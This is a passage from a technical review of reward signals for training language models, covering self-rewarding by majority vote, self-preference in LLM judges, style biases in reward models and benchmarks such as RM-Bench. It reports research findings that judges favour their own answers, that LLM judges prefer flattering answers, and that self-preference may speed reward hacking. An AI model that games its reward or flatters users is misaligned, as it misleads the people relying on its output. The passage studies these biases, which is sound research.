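Here $G$ is the number of attempts, $r_i$ is the reward used, and $r_i^{*}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nine of the ten rewards in the example are wrong, so the noise is 0.9. Rewarding each attempt by its answer's share of the votes instead gives the wrong attempts 0.6 and the correct ones 0.3, which reduces the noise to 0.58.

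The coupling measure shows how closely the rewards follow the policy's own opinion:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|r_i - \tilde r_i\right|$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the reward that attempt $i$ would get from its own model's votes alone. When one model supplies all the votes, the two rewards are identical and the coupling is 1. A third measure records whether the errors consist more of undeserved rewards or of missing ones.

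To vary these properties separately, the researchers trained a small model on arithmetic and added artificial errors to otherwise correct rewards. More noise slowed learning, and enough of it made training collapse. Rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Strong coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and tested it on six sets of competition-style problems. The table gives its average accuracy and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts.

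| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's judgement of its solutions | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of the model's own votes | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority of the model's own votes | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Votes pooled from two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

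Letting the model judge its own solutions cut its accuracy almost in half. Overall, the rewards from self-judging were less closely tied to the model's votes than the rewards from majority voting, but they could still be strongly tied to those votes on wrong answers. A judge can also accept any wrong solution that looks convincing, whereas majority voting at least requires several attempts to reach the same answer.

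The right-hand column shows the narrowing expected from the joke example. Rewarding the share of votes raised average accuracy slightly, but the model solved far fewer problems when given eight attempts at each. Its answers had become more consistent, and on many problems it had probably stopped producing the correct answer at all.

The proposed remedy trains two models together and pools their votes. Suppose five of model A's eight attempts give 12 and three give the correct 15, while six of model B's attempts give 15 and two give 12. The pooled vote is nine to seven for 15, so A's wrong answers of 12 no longer earn a reward, and the coupling for A's attempts falls from 1 to 0. When the pooled vote is uncertain, the method also relies more on partial rewards and trains on fewer of the majority's attempts. Finally, it merges the two models into one, so running the result takes no more compute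 than before.

This brought accuracy to within a relative 4% of training on known answers, and a relative 6% above the best earlier method. But if A and B make the same mistake, pooling their votes makes it look more certain. The experiments also cover maths problems with a single correct answer. There is no obvious way to take a majority vote on which letter of condolence is best, so the remedy doesn't carry over directly to the kinds of writing where style matters most.

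### Checklists

A judge that checks specific criteria has less room for taste than one that gives an overall grade. Developers increasingly use lists of such criteria, called rubrics, to test models and to supply rewards in training. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines whether rubrics remove self-preference.

Two of the three benchmarks the researchers used have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as avoiding commas. For LiveCodeBench, the judge reads a computer program and decides whether it passes each test. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as satisfied, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. If it wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is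 2.

HealthBench, the third test, has 48,562 criteria for grading medical conversations, many of them subjective. No program can check the subjective ones, so the reference grade was the majority vote of five judge models from different companies.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
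| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Most of the ratios are above 1, though many are close to it, and on medical conversations some judges were harder on themselves than on others. GPT-5's figure of 20 looks extreme partly because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code and rarely passed other models' faulty programs. Its own bugs may also have been subtler. When the comparison was limited to tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed, the ratios were still about 5 to 12, depending on the other model. Plausibly, the misunderstanding that caused a bug also kept GPT-5 from seeing it.

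Checklists reduced self-preference compared with asking which of two answers was better, but no more than asking for a single overall score did. On HealthBench, GPT-5's scores favoured its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, after correction for its general strictness. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy.

Pombal and colleagues also used these ratios to test the two proposed causes on nine open models. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. It was still 1.48 among the most predictable programs, so familiar wording can't fully explain the effect there. On HealthBench, the most predictable answers had a ratio of 1.03. The ratio also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest. If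 a self-grading model overlooks more mistakes in its longer answers, training on its grades could make its answers longer.

Hiding who wrote each answer does not always stop models from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without being told who wrote it. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, by about 8%. Removing the checklist from the instructions also made little difference, and seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

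### Judges that reason first

Reasoning before the verdict makes judges more accurate, but it doesn't reliably make them fairer to other models. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of the IFEval criteria correctly and had a self-preference ratio of 0.98. With high reasoning effort, it judged 92% correctly and had a ratio of 1.63. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort. These ratios are all highly uncertain, so they don't establish that reasoning makes self-preference worse. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in Qwen models.

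For training, a judge's overall accuracy may matter more than the share of its mistakes that favour its own answers. A judge that makes half as many mistakes supplies better rewards, even if that share is larger.

Combining judges helped more. When five judges from different families voted on each LiveCodeBench criterion, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2. Some bias remained, partly because the judges shared some errors. On tests that every model's program had failed, their verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict, which means they wrongly passed some of the same programs.

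Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking when checklists supply the training reward, but they tested only grading. They found that self-preference on IFEval fell when they dropped the criteria on which judges disagreed most. A developer could apply the same filter to a training reward, but it would probably remove mostly criteria about tone and communication, because judges have more room to disagree about whether an answer is reassuring than about whether it contains a comma.

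## Testing reward models on style against substance

Before training a policy, a developer can use a fixed set of answers to test whether a reward model scores a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. RewardBench, the most widely used set, is poorly suited to this. The better answer in a RewardBench pair usually comes from a stronger language model than the worse one, so a reward model can do well by recognising the stronger model's style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes an even simpler cue in the maths pairs, where the preferred answer often puts its result in a box and the rejected one puts it after the word "Answer". Scores on RewardBench are also close to the maximum, which makes good reward models hard to distinguish.

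### A right and a wrong answer in three styles

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs, so that authorship would not reveal which was right. To get a wrong answer to a general question, they prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into the correct one, and people checked the results. For maths and programming, they sampled several attempts and kept one right answer and one wrong one. Other prompts test safety, where the right answer may be to help or to refuse. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts.

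GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. For general questions, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles. The reward model scores all six answers to a prompt, which gives nine comparisons between a correct answer and a wrong one.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, with Markdown |
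|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct, with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones, so a reward model that scored answers only on how elaborate they were would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

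In one prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, a difference of 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

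Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table gives the accuracy of some of them, along with newer scores that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX 8B | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
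| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

*RM-Bench* reports 46.6% accuracy on the hard comparisons for the model with the best overall average, but its abstract gives that figure as the average of state-of-the-art models under style interference. Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on the hard comparisons and seven scored above.

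A reward model with a hard accuracy near 50% may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 2024 Skywork model picked the correct answer three times out of four when the styles matched, but its preference for the more elaborate style was about strong enough to cancel that ability. Its hard accuracy also varied widely between subjects. It was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in programming, so it must have been much higher on the general and safety prompts to bring the average near 50%.

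Hard accuracy depends both on how well a reward model detects errors and on how strongly it favours elaborate answers. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy better isolates the preference for elaborate answers. This gap was 42 points for the 2024 Skywork model and minus 12 for SOLAR, which tended to favour plainer answers.

Scoring correctness and verbosity separately didn't solve the problem either. Nemotron produces both scores, but when Liu and colleagues plotted them, the correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only on the safety prompts. In maths and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

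Models trained with DPO did slightly better than ordinary reward models trained on the same data, but only when the score compared an answer's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference policy. Without that comparison, average accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. Raw probability depends heavily on how short and predictable an answer is, which may be why it is such a poor measure of correctness.

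### Newer reward models

The 2025 Skywork-V2 series does much better. The last two models in the table have the same size and base model (Llama 3.1 8B) as the 2024 Skywork model, but their hard accuracy is 86.5% and 93.5%, up from 46.6%. New training data and methods must account for most of the improvement. In *Patterning in Practice*, a Gemma 2 9B model trained on the older Skywork data reached only 42.4%, which is consistent with this explanation.

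So the claim that leading reward models do no better than chance under style interference is out of date. The newer scores may still overstate the models' ability, because RM-Bench had been public since 2024 and developers could choose their data and settings with it in mind. There are signs that this happened with RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on the old and new versions of that test agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models the research team had trained itself.

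RM-Bench covers only two aspects of style, length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a reward model with a different bias, a strong preference for programming answers that contain code but no explanation.

### Comparing the model with readers

The counterfactual tests of bold text and lists could not distinguish bias from good judgement, because people had not judged the same pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements as well.

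The researchers studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Comparing a rewrite with the original answer would also have picked up any side effects of rewriting, such as GPT-4o's own phrasing, which both rewrites share.

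Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's, which is unrelated to the usual sense of matching confidence to accuracy. By this standard, a model's skew should match the human skew, which need not be 50%.

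One study tested four reward models trained on the older Skywork data and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and padded ones 60.1% of the time. Across all five features tested, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The result for structure supports the case for formatting. Structure produced the highest skew, but it was also where the reward models disagreed least with readers, about 15% of the time, because readers preferred the structured versions about as often as the models did. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Perhaps vague claims remain in preference data because they are hard to fault, like the answer that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

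On the sycophancy pairs, people chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often, while the LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs, so they often chose flattery on different pairs than people did.

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Readers could declare a tie, but the paper's formula counts any pair without a majority for the exaggerated version as a vote against it. So when readers saw no difference, a reward model counts as wrong if it scores the exaggerated version even slightly higher.

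### A weak leaning in the data

To see where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the models' training data. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

In the counterfactual pairs, the correlation between having a feature and being preferred, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The model clearly tended to choose responses with these features, while people slightly disliked them on the whole. Structure was an exception, as people liked it too.

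With jargon, for example, the preference in the training data was small (54.4%), and technical answers may have won because experts wrote better answers, not because of the vocabulary. When the researchers varied only the jargon, people liked it less than the training data had suggested, but the reward models had learned to give higher scores for it. Singhal and colleagues had found a similar pattern for length, where scores correlated strongly with longer answers even though the data favored them only slightly.

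### Teaching with exaggerated wrong answers

The remedy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is to add new training pairs. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. If people had preferred answer A to answer B, the new pair labels A as better than a version of B with jargon added. A reward model that favors jargon will tend to rank this pair wrongly, and training then weakens that preference. The researchers also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

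| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. The smaller changes are uncertain because each feature has only 100 pairs with human judgements.

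Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection, which fits the design. The added feature is always in the rejected response, so training lowers its value even if the reward model already valued it correctly or too little. Before the correction, the models' skew toward structure matched people's, and their skew toward sycophancy was lower. A developer could avoid overcorrecting by measuring human preferences first and correcting only the features that the model overvalues.

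### Padded and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three Skywork-V2 models, a recent Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test the effect of length, they used school maths problems, where an answer can grow without becoming more or less correct. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers kept one correct solution and one wrong one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

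A reward model that ignores padding should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whatever their lengths. DeBERTa did no better than chance with the 171-word solutions, but it usually chose the correct solution when that was the longer one. It couldn't do the maths and was choosing by length.

Several of the newer reward models became less accurate when the correct solution was padded, sometimes preferring a wrong answer of ordinary length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. Some of the drop could be justified if the padding introduced mistakes.

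The Skywork-V2 Llama model penalised padding, as some other models did, but on RM-Bench it still did better when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. The tests probably cover different kinds of length. The concise maths answers in RM-Bench are summaries, so the detailed versions restore some of the working, while the 477-word solutions add words to working that was already complete.

To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer, using questions from four sets on maths, common sense and general knowledge. They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should rank the possibilities in this order:

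$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models preferred plainly stated wrong answers to the same answers with a hedge, the reverse of the correct ranking. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often chose a plainly stated wrong answer instead.

When the researchers also moved the correct answer among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, results varied by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option.

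### Removing a direction

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to retrain their reward models. Fein and colleagues instead changed how a finished model computes its score. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $h$, called its activations. The researchers collected the activations for a set of verbose correct solutions and for concise solutions to the same problems. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that roughly represents verbosity:

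$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert} \qquad\qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The second formula removes the part of the activations that lies along $p$. The number α sets how much to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. The last layer then computes the score from $h'$ as usual.

If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights $w$, this changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. Suppose a padded solution measures 2 along the direction and a concise one 0.5, and the model subtracts 0.4 points per unit. The padded solution then loses 0.6 points relative to the concise one, and removing the direction restores them. If the model had instead added 0.4 points per unit, removing the direction would have eliminated the padded solution's 0.6-point advantage. The same procedure can therefore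 correct both DeBERTa's bias toward long answers and the newer models' bias against them.

The correction worked for length and hedging, and it reduced the variation due to order in three of the models. The gap between padded and concise solutions narrowed, and hedged correct answers won more often. After the correction for hedging, the models preferred plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong, which is more useful than raising the score of every hedge.

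The best amount of a bias to remove differs between models. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had got the question right. Fully removing the confidence bias raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B model. For the Skywork-V2 Llama model, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged. The Llama model's preference for high confidence apparently contained information about which answers were right, and full removal discarded it.

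With the length, order and hedging corrections combined, general accuracy fell only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. The researchers call this non-inferior within a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, because about 5 points separate the top five models on that leaderboard, but the observed loss was only 0.8 points.

The researchers also tested the length correction in best-of-n sampling, with 64 candidates per prompt. On general prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The starting figure was already far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured, although the prompts and policies differ. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For general prompts, the researchers had to estimate a new direction from similar prompts,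 so a developer can't assume that a direction found in maths will work on other kinds of prompts.

### Biases that resisted

The same treatment did not work on the bias towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly, added a suggested answer to the user's message, and checked whether the model then favoured that answer.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
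|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Whenever removing a direction for agreement lowered the first figure, it also lowered the second or made something else worse. This makes sense if the model has a single internal signal for "the answer matches what the user said", which helps when the user is right.

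The first column reflects more than sycophancy. DeBERTa chose the correct answer to every one of these questions when the prompt contained no suggestion, but only 60.2% of the time when the user suggested that answer. Deference to the user can't explain that drop. DeBERTa's choices seem to change whenever the wording of the prompt does, which probably also explains some of its agreement with wrong suggestions.

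The other resistant bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. Using 4,800 answers and ten language models, the researchers measured how much more predictable each answer was to one model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, than to a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations were positive in some cases and negative in others, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value but reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. The researchers argue that correcting along a single direction can't remove this bias because it has many sources, varies with the prompt, and is hard to separate from content.

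Malik and colleagues found a related form of self-preference when they had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or a close relative, a little higher than the other groups did. Better writing by one language model can't explain the difference, because all the groups ranked the same answers. The effect remained when the researchers compared reward models trained on the same data.

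### From test scores to trained policies

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues checked which reward-model test scores predict the quality of the trained policy, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, each reward model picked from 16 answers, and its choices became the training data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting models, casting 12,190 votes.

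The best policy scored 1216 and the starting model scored 1178, a gap that corresponds to the best policy winning about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model. Five of the nine reward models are also in the top 20 on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench hard | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024) | 70.1% | 46.6% | 1176 |
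| Nemotron 340B | 69.5% | 56.1% | 1172 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 69.0% | 50.2% | 1200 |
| InternLM2 20B | 68.3% | 50.7% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 7B | 67.1% | 45.1% | 1204 |

The reward model with the lowest scores on RM-Bench produced the policy that voters liked best, and the one with the highest hard accuracy produced the policy they liked least. Five models whose averages differ by three points can't establish a trend. Voters also like some style features, so a policy trained with a reward model that gives less weight to style may get fewer votes even if its answers are no worse.

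Accuracy at predicting individual human votes was the best predictor of the outcome. The correlation was higher still, up to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues used a reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. That is plausible, but with nine policies a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and they picked it as the highest of many. The accompanying paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports a negative correlation for RewardBench among top models.

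A scorer can predict votes without recognising substance. On the harder prompts, a baseline that used only length matched 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than Nemotron's 59.3%. On questions with a known answer, the baseline was right 46% of the time and Nemotron 61%. When the researchers corrected the policies' Arena scores for style, accuracy on votes predicted the scores slightly less well than before, while accuracy on questions with known answers predicted them equally well.

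RewardBench 2 has four or more answers per prompt and covers factual errors, exact instructions, maths, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from an open model, Tulu 3 8B. Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models, three of which were deliberately poor. The table shows the other 14. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

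| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with preference data matching the PPO prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, with other preference data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest test scores and made the best selections, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in later training, so even a modest mismatch seems to matter. In the first row, reward models scoring 49.8 and 68.7 produced about equally good policies. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, also found that reward models with different test scores performed similarly in PPO.

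The scale of the scores may explain some of the difference between best-of-n and PPO, because rescaling them acts like changing β in PPO but has no effect on best-of-n. Malik and colleagues retried the mismatched models with β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and the gap remained, but these two values cover only a narrow range.

None of these outcomes shows whether the policy's style changed, because votes mix style with quality and the PPO tasks mostly measure skills. *RM-Bench* checks this directly, using four policies trained with PPO against reward models that differed only in their preference data. Policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on general questions lost less of their score when an automated chat test corrected for length and Markdown. This result is encouraging, but four policies are a small sample.

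The evidence is weaker for the paper's wider claim of a strong correlation with policy performance. Across maths, programming and safety tasks, the correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. That p-value is consistent with 12 data points, which would be the same four policies counted once for each kind of task. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy to predict the maths and safety results but normal accuracy for programming, arguing that code has a more uniform style.
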